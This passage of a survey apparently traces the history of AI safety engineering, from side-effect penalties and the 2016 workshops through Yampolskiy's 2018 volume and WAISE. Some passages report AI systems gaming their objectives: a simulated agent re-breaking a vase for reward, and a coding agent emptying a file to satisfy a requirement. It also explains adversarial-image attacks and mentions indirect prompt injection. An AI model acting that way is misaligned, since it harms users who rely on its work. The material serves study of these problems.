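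The choice of baseline also causes problems. If *d* measures distance from the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a dish of sushi moves along a belt toward a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, the program took the dish off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it. They then tried a different baseline, the state the world would have been in if the program had done nothing. In a second simulation, the program using this baseline earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then put the vase back to be smashed, because it would have broken without the program. Their solution compares each action with doing nothing at that moment and includes the delayed effects of both.

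They also had to decide how to measure change. A simple measure, whether the robot can still get back to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead average, over all possible states, how much harder the robot has made it to reach each one, regardless of how much the vases' owner values that state. This penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but less than twice as much. If each vase is either intact or broken, and the robot could break any of them, breaking the first puts half of all arrangements permanently out of reach, a penalty of 0.5. The second adds 0.25, the third 0.125, and so on.

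Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, now provide less artificial examples. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to write a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent met the requirement by emptying the second file. Leading agents completed 95% of 150 such tasks, but only 37% without the harm the researchers were testing for. Those rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers reworded ordinary tasks until an earlier agent caused harm and then kept the best examples. But the agents they tested were all stronger than those used to find the examples, so greater ability had not removed the problem.

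### Risk and ignorance

Varshney (2016), *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty for harmful events. An unwanted event counts as harmful only if its cost exceeds some threshold, so a broken vase is not a safety problem by this definition. Risk assumes known probabilities, while epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities themselves, which more knowledge could in principle reduce.

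He then compares this definition with what machine learning normally minimizes. Let *X* be the input, such as a scan, *Y* the correct answer, *h* the model, and *L* the loss, a number that grows with the error. The expected loss is

R(*h*) = E[*L*(*h*(*X*), *Y*)] = ∬ *L*(*h*(*x*), *y*) · *f*(*x*, *y*) d*y* d*x*,

where *f* is the probability density of each combination of input and answer. Nobody knows *f*, so the learner minimizes the average loss over *m* training examples instead:

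R_emp(*h*) = (1/*m*) · Σ *L*(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ).

With enough examples from the same source, the average approaches the expected loss. But the average can be badly misleading when some errors are rare and serious. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a dangerous disease. Model A always detects it but misdiagnoses 1% of patients without it. Model B misdiagnoses only 0.5% of patients without the disease but always misses it in those who have it. If all errors count equally, B looks almost twice as good, with an error rate of 0.51% to A's 1%. If a missed case counts as much as 1,000 other errors, B's expected loss is 0.105 per patient, about ten times A's 0.01.

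Even with the right penalty for each kind of error, the learner can only measure loss on its sample. A sample of 5,000 patients has a 61% chance of including nobody with the disease. B then has the lower average loss, however large the penalty for a missed case, because the sample contains no missed cases. Varshney adds that the training data may come from the wrong population, and that a model used on only a handful of patients may do much worse on them than its long-run average. He therefore separates medical diagnosis, lending and sentencing, where safety matters, from uses such as choosing a news story for a web page, where mistakes do little harm and data is plentiful.

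His remedies come from four strategies that engineers already used:

- **Inherently safe design** removes the hazard, as when a builder fills an airship with something other than hydrogen. Varshney's counterparts are models that people can interpret and models that use only causes of the outcome as inputs.
- **Safety reserves** make a structure stronger than its expected load requires. In machine learning, the designer picks the model whose worst case, over the conditions it might meet, is least bad relative to the best achievable.
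- **Safe fail** means that a system stays safe when it fails, like a fuse. A model can decline to answer and pass the case to a person.
- **Procedural safeguards** include training, warnings and audits. Varshney adds software that guides inexperienced users, and open code and data that outsiders can inspect.

Safety reserves can change which model is preferable. Suppose a hospital expects 90% of its patients to come from one population and 10% from another, and the lowest achievable error rates are 1% and 3%, respectively. A model with error rates of 1% and 12% averages 2.1%, while one with 2% and 4% averages 2.2%. But the first model's error rate in the smaller population is four times the minimum, while the second model's is at most twice the minimum in either population. A hospital unsure of the 90% estimate should choose the second model.

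The airship comparison is weaker because helium can't burn, whereas a model that people can interpret can still be wrong. Interpretability helps them find a hazard but doesn't remove it. Varshney explains that safe fail can also miss errors, because many models have low confidence near the boundary between two answers, but far from any training data the location of that boundary is a guess, and a model can be confidently wrong there. He recommends sending any patient with a rare combination of features to a person, whatever the model's confidence.

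Varshney and Amodei's group both worry about data that differ from the training set, but otherwise Varshney divides the subject by consequence and Amodei's group by cause. Varshney's definition would justify an engineer in ignoring a broken vase, but it does little to explain why a robot would break one. The list from Amodei's group explains that well, though it doesn't set a level of harm at which an accident becomes serious. In October 2016, Varshney co-wrote *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, which extends his definition to machines that act in the physical world.

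### The Pittsburgh workshop

Proponents of the two approaches met in public at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on June 28, 2016, at the third of four AI workshops that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held that year. The organizers asked how to bring together the people who build, apply and assure AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016). This time safety engineers heard about the event beforehand, when Petras forwarded the details to a system safety mailing list 11 days before it (*Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop*, 2016).

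Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* lists 17 speakers in four sessions. They included Dietterich; Claire Tomlin of Berkeley, who works on control systems; Jeannette Wing of Microsoft; and the heads of two government research offices. The five speakers in the last session, on systems and safety engineering, included Drew Bagnell of Uber and Brian Murray of the car parts maker ZF. A smaller technical workshop the day before included Horvitz, Amodei and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute.

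William Scherlis, the software researcher who organized the event, wanted an engineering practice for AI with safety built in from the start. *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016) quotes him saying that the field was still at a formative stage. Michael Wagner of Carnegie Mellon showed a difficulty such a practice would face. He presented a one-line requirement, that a car shall stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk, alongside an aviation standard's definition of validation as checking whether the requirements are correct and complete. He then broke down an argument that a pedestrian is present into data, a conclusion, and a rule that connects them. In an ordinary program, an engineer can read and challenge the rule, but a neural network learns it from examples and stores it across millions of numbers.

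The AI researchers talked more about what a model leaves out. Dietterich distinguished errors within a model from events the model doesn't represent, and suggested running several different models side by side to catch those events. Amodei, presenting the five problems less than a week after their publication, described long-term fears as extreme versions of accident risk and thought it too early to work on them directly. Many speakers agreed that superintelligence was not the immediate concern. Andrew Moore, the university's dean of computer science, warned that a single accident could frighten the public and halt research that would save many lives. He therefore also saw safety as a condition for keeping AI research going, whether or not Bostrom was right.

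The White House office published its conclusions in October. It reprinted the five problems in full, then listed what AI practitioners could learn from builders of aircraft, bridges and power plants, including how to verify and validate a system and how to build a safety case. It recommended that AI and safety professionals work together toward "a mature field of AI safety engineering". Yampolskiy had used the phrase in 2011, but the office's meaning was much closer to SAFECOMP's. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) welcomed a different recommendation, to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and their challenges.

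### Asilomar and the calls for papers

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held its second conference, at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), breakout groups discussed principles that participants could agree on, and these discussions produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. One principle calls for funding to study how to make future systems robust, so that they do what people want without malfunctioning or being hacked. It is as broad as anything in the 2015 letter and added no new technical problem. But the participants included Amodei, whom the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar bios* (2017) introduced as a co-author of the newer list of problems, "Concrete Problems".

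Machine-learning workshops did more to turn the problems into research that others could review. The first "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" took place in New York on June 23, 2016, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its organizers included Dietterich, two MIRI researchers and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, who co-wrote the list with five others. Steinhardt (2016) had issued the call for papers, *CfP*, in April, more than two months before the list appeared, so the list didn't create this workshop. The two still had several concerns in common. Steinhardt asked for work on robustness, adaptation and monitoring, and described distributional shift at length without using the name.

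The second edition was held that December at NIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, in Barcelona. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* counts 29 papers and describes the workshops as a way to embed safety in the wider field and give its researchers somewhere to publish. By 2017 the call for papers in ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* used the term "distributional shift" and also mentioned adversaries, corrupted data and models that make the wrong assumptions. Its three themes did not mention side effects or reward hacking. Machine-learning researchers had studied changing data for years, whereas Amodei and colleagues had found little earlier work on wrong objectives. In 2018 the organizers of WAISE reused the list of all five problems in their call for papers at a safety engineering conference.

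## The 2018 volume Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security

As an edited book, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (Yampolskiy, 2018) could cover far more of AI safety than the machine-learning workshops of 2016 and 2017, which took up the parts that suited their own field. Published by CRC Press, it has 28 chapters by 46 authors and runs to 474 pages. The first part, "Concerns of Luminaries", reprints 11 texts that had appeared between 2000 and 2017, according to *An essential collection on AI safety and security* (Häggström, 2018). The second part, "Responses of Scholars", has 17 chapters, including one by Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden.

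The first part is in roughly chronological order, as Michaël Trazzi explains in *Book review AI safety and security*. It opens with Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who warned in 2000 about self-replicating technology. Ray Kurzweil responded in 2005 by proposing defenses that can also replicate. Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) is an early statement of instrumental convergence. The second part covers topics ranging from encrypting robots' messages to international relations theory. Trazzi says its chapters were written for the book, though David Jilk's chapter had been online since April 2016.

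Sorting the authors by their main field gives this division:

| Field | Authors | Chapters | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, machine learning and cognitive modeling | 18 | 5 | Ian Goodfellow, Francesca Rossi |
| AI risk and existential risk | 9 | 8 | Nick Bostrom, Nate Soares |
| Robotics and cybernetics | 5 | 2 | David Portugal, Kevin Warwick |
| Economics, politics and foreign affairs | 4 | 4 | James Miller, Matt Chessen |
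| Mathematics and physics | 3 | 3 | Edward Frenkel, Max Tegmark |
| Philosophy and ethics | 3 | 2 | Mark Walker, Steven Umbrello |
| Technology entrepreneurs and writers | 3 | 3 | Bill Joy, David Brin |
| Other | 1 | 1 | Gus Bekdash |

Several of these placements are debatable, but none of the 28 chapters appears to come from people who build or certify safety-critical systems. Portugal and his colleagues come closest in practice. They add encryption to ROS, a software framework for research robots that sends messages between a robot's parts as plain text. In a critical review, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), Bayesian Investor questions why papers like this one belong in the book at all. The absence of safety engineers is odd, because Yampolskiy also sat on the steering committee of WAISE, which they hosted.

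### Sixteen failures and one attack too many

Yampolskiy's preface covers the history of AI, focusing on its failures and how people might have prevented them, according to J. Beidler, an emeritus professor at the University of Scranton whose review the publisher quotes. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) had already published a timeline of 16 such failures in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*. (The second author appears to be Microsoft's spell checker.) The timeline includes only mistakes made by the intelligence a system was designed to have, and it excludes hacking. It starts in 1959 with a "General Problem Solver" that could not solve real-world problems. Its six entries for 2016 include a fatal crash of a self-driving car and a champion-level Go program that lost a game. They conclude from these failures that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X, and they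 predict that failures will become more frequent and more serious as AI grows more capable.

The timeline only weakly supports the forecast. Ten of the 16 entries date from 2015 and 2016, but by then there were also far more AI systems in use and more reporters covering them. A safety engineer would want the number of failures per hour of operation, which nobody can work out from press reports. The list also ignores severity, so a lost Go game counts the same as a death, whereas Varshney's severity threshold would exclude the game.

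The word "security" in the title refers to protection against attackers. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that a safety mechanism isn't functional unless it can resist malicious people. Cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, since a company that loses some data can try again. They argue that AI safety has to stop every attack, because with a superintelligent system one successful attack could leave no second chance. They also believe that every security system eventually fails, which means this goal cannot be met. Yampolskiy repeated the contrast a few months after the book came out, in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018).

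If a mechanism stops 99.9% of attempts to get past it, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops 1,000 in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An engineer would compare the failure rate with a tolerable one, but if the possible harm is unlimited, no rate above zero is tolerable and no safety case could succeed. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker apply this zero-tolerance standard only to general AI. They rate a safety failure in today's narrower systems about as serious as an ordinary security failure, which leaves room for acceptable risk. Their problem definition is wider than that of IEC 61508 because it includes deliberate attack, and it is much stricter for general AI.

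### Adversarial examples on paper

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Before 2016, researchers who attacked neural networks this way fed the altered file directly into the model. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) asked whether the alteration would still work after the image was printed and photographed. The book reprints their paper as chapter 8.

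Let *X* be an image whose color values run from 0 to 255, *y* its correct label, and *J*(*X*, *y*) a cost that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The "fast" method works out which direction of change in each value would raise the cost, then moves every value by the same amount ε:

*X*_adv = *X* + ε · sign(∇*J*(*X*, *y*)).

At ε = 16, people see slight noise at most. Two slower methods take many steps of size 1 while staying within ε of the original image. One makes the correct label less likely. The other pushes the model toward the label it gave the lowest probability, so that it classifies a dog as an airplane instead of as another breed of dog.

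Kurakin and colleagues ran each method on 102 randomly chosen images, printed the results on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, without careful control of light or angle. The model was Inception v3, a standard image classifier. These are its accuracies at ε = 16, along with the "destruction rate", the share of successful attacks that printing and photographing undid:

| Method | Altered files | Photos of altered images | Photos of clean images | Destruction rate |
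|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Small steps away from the correct label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Small steps toward the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The attack method that was most effective on digital images was the least effective on printed ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the slower methods rely on subtler patterns, which a printer and camera destroy more easily. They calculate that an attacker using the fast method could expect the model to misclassify about two-thirds of the photographed images. But the model also misclassified a fifth of the photos of unaltered images, so the attack raised the error rate by about 43 percentage points. An attacker who chooses which images to use can do much better. When the researchers kept only images that the model had already misclassified with high confidence after the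 fast attack, it classified 5.1% of the photos correctly. The printouts also fooled a phone app that ran a different model.

A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), judged that these printouts seemed to work only in limited settings, such as directly in front of the camera. Kurakin and colleagues had not tried to make their alterations keep working when photographed, and they expected attacks that took the camera into account to do better. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) supports this. The experimenters repeated the test with an iPhone 13 Pro, but computed each alteration from the model's outputs on the photographs. This cut accuracy to zero in many cases, though they used only six images.

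By 2026, ten years after the printouts, the concern had spread from pictures to text, and testers still had to check how each system responded to hostile inputs. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development and clinical trials, includes a check that an agent resists indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

### Learning what to value

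Chapter 7, "The Value Learning Problem" by Nate Soares of MIRI, deals with wrong objectives rather than hostile inputs. MIRI first released it as the last of six reports on its research agenda. Soares argues that greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine adopt its makers' intentions, just as people can understand how natural selection produced them without feeling any need to change their preferences to suit it.

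He therefore considers systems that learn what to value from labeled examples. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes as good or bad, and the people shown are both happy and smiling in every good scene and neither in any bad one. The rules "people are happy" and "people are smiling" each classify all 1,000 correctly, and both would work on new scenes from the same source. But a system that acts on the second rule will look for whatever produces the most smiles, which might be surgery. The sample-size guarantee in statistical learning theory doesn't help, because the system itself steers toward cases unlike its training data. A safer learner would notice that the examples fit both rules and ask someone which is right.

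The concepts used to define a goal can also change. Bayesian Investor retells Soares's example of a machine that has to make diamond, which its designers define in terms of carbon atoms. If the machine adopts a better theory, in which the world consists of protons, neutrons and electrons, it needs a way to recognize which of them make up carbon.

AI companies now train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which is a form of learning values from examples. These models can explain why smiling isn't the same as happiness, so the difficulty is now in acting on what people mean rather than understanding it. The coding agent that emptied a file to meet its requirement could probably have explained why the file's owner would object.

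### The distance between two orderings

In Chapter 18, Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and Brent Venable present a way to measure how far a person's preferences, as learned by a system, depart from an ethical standard. They store the preferences in a CP-net (conditional preference network), a compact set of rules such as "if the car is a convertible, I prefer red".

Take a self-driving car with two choices to make, its speed and its route. The passenger always prefers fast to slow. At high speed the passenger prefers the short route past a school, and at low speed the bypass. The ethical rules always favor the bypass. They favor driving slowly past the school and fast on the bypass. Each set of rules produces a complete ranking:

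| Rank | Passenger | Ethical rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast, past the school | Fast, bypass |
| 2 | Fast, bypass | Slow, bypass |
| 3 | Slow, bypass | Slow, past the school |
| 4 | Slow, past the school | Fast, past the school |

The Kendall tau distance is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. Four outcomes make six pairs, and the rankings disagree on three of them, all involving the fast drive past the school, so the distance is 3 out of a possible 6.

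*Preferences and ethical principles in decision making* describes how the same researchers use such a distance to check whether a person's preferences are close enough to the ethical ones. If the limit in this example were 2, the car would reject the passenger's first choice and could try the second, which ranks first under the ethical rules. The passenger would then give up only one place in their own ranking. In the researchers' experiments, following the ethical principles also did not make decisions significantly worse by people's own preferences.

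Counting pairs soon becomes impractical, because 20 yes-or-no features give over a million outcomes and about 550 billion pairs. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) presents two approximations that a computer can calculate in time polynomial in the number of features. The later *CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained to learn the distance. Researchers were still working with CP-nets in 2025, for example to combine several people's preferences.

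The distance counts every reversed pair equally, so it leaves out severity, which is one of the two parts of risk in engineering. Suppose a second passenger likes driving slowly past the school best, then slow on the bypass, then fast on the bypass, and ranks speeding past the school last. This ranking is also 3 pairs away from the ethical one, although both rankings put speeding past the school, the dangerous option, last. The method also requires someone to write the ethical rules.

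### What no checker can decide

Chapter 16, *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016), is the closest in subject to safety engineering. Jilk objects to words such as "guarantee" and "ensure" in writing on general AI, including Bostrom's book and the 2015 research priorities. One of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants partly funded his work.

In Jilk's model, an agent alternates between acting and perceiving, and its history is the record of both. A rulebook is a set *G* of good histories within the set *H* of all possible ones. It must forbid something and always leave the agent at least one good action. An agent passes verification if, after any good history, its next action keeps the history good, whatever it perceives next. Jilk proves that no program can decide, for every agent, whether it passes. His proof uses Rice's 1953 theorem that no program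 can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute.

For any program Q, one can build an agent that runs Q one step per turn, behaves well while Q is running, and does something forbidden if Q finishes. A perfect checker of agents could therefore determine whether any Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every Q, so no program can be a perfect checker.

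The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe, which is easy for an agent that does nothing. But every change to the code would require a new proof, and for an agent that learns, the proof would have to cover everything it might perceive. Jilk thinks it would be less work to use a "governor", a small program that checks each proposed action against the rules and replaces the ones that break them. Its builders would have to verify it only once.

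Validation is the larger obstacle. The rules have to produce good outcomes, so their writers have to predict the consequences of actions, which takes a model of both physics and people. Jilk criticizes designers who avoid this difficulty by proving things only about the part of a system that makes decisions. He imagines a component that can output only "good" or "bad" and always outputs "good". Its designers can easily prove that its intentions are good, but the rest of the system determines what happens. A rule such as "never kill a human" has a similar gap, because no list of the ways to kill someone is complete.

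The theorem matters less in practice than the argument about validation. Real computers have finite memory, so strictly the theorem describes an idealization, and engineers never needed one checker for all possible agents. They approve one system at a time, for a stated use, and accept a small risk. Jilk concedes that limited forms of verification can be useful in narrow, regulated domains. *VITAL* takes that course, giving up both certainty and generality, which Jilk had argued nobody could have together. Its testers check whether an agent behaves acceptably within a specified context of use, relying on simulated attacks, reviews of the agent's intermediate steps and, where no correct answer exists, the judgment of experts.

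### Two books billed as the first

In its description of the electronic edition of *Artificial intelligence safety and security* (Yampolskiy, 2019), the publisher claims that no similar book concentrated on technical aspects and that competing books took a philosophical view for general readers. CRC Press had already published *Risks of artificial intelligence* (Müller, 2016), which it billed as the first volume of collected chapters on the risks of AI.

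Both claims can be true, since one book examines risks and the other is about building safe systems, but the books had more in common than the publisher suggested. *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) has 12 chapters, most of them from a conference on AI risk. They include a design for a self-improving system that keeps its goals, an attempt to bound the impact of AGI, and a paper by Yampolskiy himself on protecting an agent's utility function. Omohundro and Kaj Sotala wrote for both books. Jilk quotes Miles Brundage's paper on the limits of machine ethics, which is in Müller's book.

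The newer book stands out more for its work on existing systems, such as the photographed images and the unencrypted robots, whereas Müller's contributors wrote mainly about machines that nobody had built. Yampolskiy's book also includes some philosophy and writing for general readers, such as Mark Walker's introduction to ethical theory and an essay by the science fiction writer David Brin.

### Essays and experiments between the same covers

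*International Affairs* reviewed the book in May 2019 and, in an extract that the publisher quotes, found the contributions well integrated, with chapters that "speak to each other". Five months earlier, Bayesian Investor had seen few signs that many of the authors knew what the others had written, let alone that the "Responses" responded to anything, and thought half the papers showed hardly any agreement about their topic. Trazzi noticed more connections, but mostly within the first part, where later classics cite earlier ones.

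The contents mostly support Bayesian Investor's view. Jilk does cite Tegmark's chapter, but only to set aside its question of which outcomes are desirable. Mark Walker argues in chapter 27 that AI safety should judge actions by their consequences, whereas Jilk argues that nobody can predict those consequences well enough to guarantee good ones. Walker and Jilk could have answered each other in the part of the book called "Responses of Scholars". Trazzi also found that the chapters by Walker, Frenkel and Mahendra Prasad did not really address AI safety. Frenkel, a mathematician, writes about psychological trauma and concludes that people who work on AI safety need to be mentally healthy.

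The book was still useful as a survey of such different work. Few people who read Bostrom would also have looked up a paper on robot encryption, and Trazzi reports that the chapter on adversarial images made him think about security more concretely, for instance about noise on a stop sign. Häggström called the book essential but admitted that its quality was uneven and that he had an interest in its success. Beidler thought it comprehensive but best suited to specialists. The book was much less useful for defining the problem, because a reader could finish all 28 chapters without learning what evidence would show that a system was safe.

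Citations are a poor measure of the book's influence because scholars could cite earlier versions of 11 of its chapters. The 2019 review of adversarial examples credits Kurakin and colleagues with helping to start the discussion of physical attacks, but their paper had been public for two years before the book appeared. The journals that reviewed the book are a better guide to its influence. *International Affairs* and the Croatian journal *Međunarodne studije*, which published Pavuna (2019), *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security. Urednik Roman V. Yampolskiy*, both cover world politics. CRC Press eventually published a general book on AI safety that draws on safety engineering, Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*.

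## WAISE: AI safety at a dependable-systems conference, from 2018

On March 26, 2018, Rob Alexander, a lecturer in high-integrity systems engineering at the University of York, sent a *Call for Papers* (Alexander, 2018) to a mailing list for system safety engineers. It announced the First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE), to be held on September 18 in Västerås, Sweden, alongside the SAFECOMP conference. His co-organizers were Huascar Espinoza of CEA LIST, a French technology institute; Orlando Avila-García of the IT company Atos; and Andreas Theodorou of the University of Bath.

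The steering committee's six members came from groups that seldom met. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon worked on the safety of self-driving cars, and Raja Chatila was a roboticist at the Sorbonne. Stuart Russell had co-written the 2015 research priorities, and Yampolskiy had coined the phrase in the workshop's title. Mark Nitzberg came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley, and Nozha Boujemaa came from INRIA, the French computing institute. None of the biographies from the Puerto Rico meeting had described a safety engineer, so it was new for one to serve alongside Russell and Yampolskiy. Of the six, only Yampolskiy co-wrote a paper for the first workshop.

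The organizers invited people from AI, safety engineering, ethics, robotics, standardization and certification, and from industries including cars, aerospace, healthcare, agriculture and retail. They promised at least three reviewers per paper and left 13 days between the submission deadline and the decisions. Gallina, Skavhaug and colleagues (2018), in *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security*, report that SAFECOMP's five workshops together accepted 49 of 73 submissions, a rate more than twice the main conference's.

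### Five borrowed terms

The call lists 29 topics. Five of them contain the problems that Amodei and colleagues named in 2016, and four of those five survived into the next year's call:

| Problem named in 2016 | Topic in the 2018 call | Still there in 2019? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Avoiding negative side effects | Yes |
| Reward hacking | Reward hacking and training corruption | Yes |
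| Scalable oversight | Human-in-the-loop and the scalable oversight problem | No |
| Safe exploration | Simulation for safe exploration and training | Yes |
| Distributional shift | Confidence, self-esteem and the distributional shift problem | Yes |

The organizers joined four of the five terms to something else, and pairing "scalable oversight" with "human in the loop" shifted its meaning. Amodei and colleagues used "scalable oversight" to mean training a system well when people can check only a little of its work, whereas a "human in the loop" is usually someone who supervises a finished system, such as a driver ready to take the wheel.

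Most of the other topics came from engineering or law, including safety standards and certification, risk assessment, continuous verification and validation, and liability. Amodei and colleagues had not addressed who should approve the cleaning robot before it starts work or who should pay if it breaks a vase. Another topic was runtime monitoring, in which software checks a system while it operates and responds if something goes wrong. The organizers also listed the alignment of values and goals, the weaponization of AI, and the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whom to sacrifice when someone must die.

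The 2016 vocabulary was already spreading among AI researchers. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had introduced small simulated worlds to test for side effects, unsafe exploration and several related problems. The engineers were slower to adopt it. Only one paper presented in Västerås used any of the five terms in its title, and that term was distribution shift.

dblp's *37th SAFECOMP Workshops 2018* (2018), part of a computer science bibliography, lists 17 WAISE papers, more than at any of the other four workshops. Five deal with uncertainty and training data, including one by Shafaei, Kugele and colleagues, in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, on automated driving. Four concern how to argue for, license or approve a system, and three concern making a component more robust or assessing risk during operation. Three more cover moral responsibility, autonomous weapons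 and how a software agent can explain its choices.

The last two papers are closer in subject to the Puerto Rico meeting. Gopal Sarma, Nick Hay and Adam Safron wanted scientists to replicate key findings about human values before anyone based value alignment on them. Vahid Behzadan, Arslan Munir and Yampolskiy proposed analyzing harmful behavior in AI and AGI as if it were a psychological disorder.

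### A safety case for a system that keeps learning

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, addressed a kind of system that is particularly difficult for safety engineers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behavior to get more reward. If it keeps learning in service, its behavior may change from one day to the next. A conventional safety case depends on predictions that engineers made during design, so it becomes less convincing when those predictions are no longer accurate.

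John Bragg, who worked for the missile maker MBDA, and Ibrahim Habli of York start with the claim that the system is "acceptably safe". Someone first has to define the system, its environment and what the people affected would accept. They then divide the claim into four parts:

- The system's present configuration is safe.
- When the system learns something, it can change its behavior without introducing a new hazard.
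- If it can't do that, it can move safely into a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

Suppose a warehouse robot learns a faster route that crosses a walkway. To support the second claim, its makers need evidence, before the robot uses the route, that it adds no danger. Without that evidence, the robot has to stop. The other two claims require that it can brake without dropping its load and that it won't come to rest in front of a fire exit.

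Bragg and Habli provide the structure of a safety case but leave the evidence to later work. The second claim is the hardest to support. Jilk had pointed out that every change to an agent's code would require a new proof, and a continually learning system is always changing. Evidence collected during operation could help only if it is available before the robot reaches the walkway.

Bragg and Habli also identify a trade-off in how tightly to restrict learning. Citing Amodei and colleagues, they note that a system that is never allowed to do anything wrong might never discover the safest course of action. Training in simulation avoids injuries, but the real environment will differ from the simulated one. They also consider letting a system update its own safety case as it learns, an idea they call highly contentious. The obvious danger is that if the robot mistakes a person for a shelf, a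 safety argument it generates from the same sensor data will contain the same mistake.

Unlike most engineers before them, Bragg and Habli had read the other literature on safety, and they cite Bostrom and Yampolskiy as well as Amodei. Russell had suggested that a robot's only objective should be to realize human values as fully as possible. Bragg and Habli ask whose values those would be, since people disagree about trade-offs such as safety against privacy. In their safety case, the question becomes which risks users and other affected people would accept. That is easier to investigate than human values in general, though those people may still disagree.

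### Why the test score is a lower bound

Michael Kläs and Anna Maria Vollmer considered an already trained classifier for German traffic signs. They cite a model with an error rate of 0.54% on test images. This is an excellent score, but a car that ignored one stop sign in 200 might not be safe enough. The error rate is also an average, and a car approaching a junction needs an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong about the sign in front of it.

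Kläs and Vollmer divide the uncertainty into three parts. **Model fit**, which the test score measures, covers the errors that remain even on clean images from the intended setting. **Data quality** covers the extra errors caused by fog, low sun or a dirty lens. **Scope compliance** covers the chance that the car is outside the conditions its developers tested.

A car can leave that scope by driving into a country with different signs, and its GPS receiver can detect the border crossing. It can also leave the scope when it snows. If the developers collected images only from May to October, they probably have no pictures of snow-covered signs. They can find such a gap by recording the date, place and weather for every image and comparing these records with the conditions they intend to cover.

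The test score is therefore a lower bound on the uncertainty. Kläs and Vollmer suggest placing the learned model inside a conventional program that receives an uncertainty estimate with each answer. When the estimate is high, the program can slow the car to gain time for more images, or check the sign against its map.

They outline how to combine the three parts but don't work through a calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the car is within scope, *u*_in the error rate there, adjusted for image quality, and *u*_out the error rate outside. Then

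P(wrong) = *p* · *u*_in + (1 − *p*) · *u*_out.

The developers haven't tested the model outside its scope, so they don't know *u*_out. The cautious choice is to set it to 1, as if every answer there were wrong. Apart from the 0.54%, the inputs in this table are invented:

| Situation | *u*_in | *p* | Highest P(wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day in July | 0.54% | 99.9% | 0.64% |
| Clear day in December | 0.54% | 98% | 2.5% |
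| Fog in December | 1.08% | 98% | 3.1% |
| Clear day in December, model with half the errors | 0.27% | 98% | 2.3% |
| Clear day in December, stronger evidence of being in scope | 0.54% | 99.8% | 0.74% |

If the designers allow the car to cross a junction at normal speed only when the figure is below 1%, it does so in July but slows down in December. Halving the model's errors hardly changes the December figure, which would be 2% even with a perfect model. Better evidence about scope reduces the December figure by more than two-thirds. A team in this position should find out whether the classifier works in snow instead of continuing to refine it.

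The calculation may be far too pessimistic, because the model could still read most snowy signs correctly. If it read all of them correctly, the second row would fall from 2.5% to 0.53%. To narrow that range, the developers need test images with snow, and once they have enough of those, snow is within scope. It is harder to establish where the 98% comes from.

### Boxes around the data

Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and his co-author Matthew Hill used the training data to address scope. A learned model's requirements come from its examples, so they expected any safety argument to cover the data as well as the algorithm. They looked for methods simple enough to run without special hardware.

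They first rescale every measurement to run from 0 to 1, so all the examples lie inside a cube with one dimension per measurement. Then they look for empty boxes in the cube. A program picks a random point and expands a box around it until examples block it on every side. It repeats this from other points and keeps the largest box.

One of their data sets is a classic one, with measurements of 150 iris flowers. The largest empty box spans the whole range of the first two measurements, from 0.15 to 1 on petal length, and from 0 to 0.38 on petal width. Its volume is 0.85 × 0.38, or about 32% of the cube. Every narrow petal in the data is also very short, but a classifier trained on these flowers would still name a species for a long, narrow petal.

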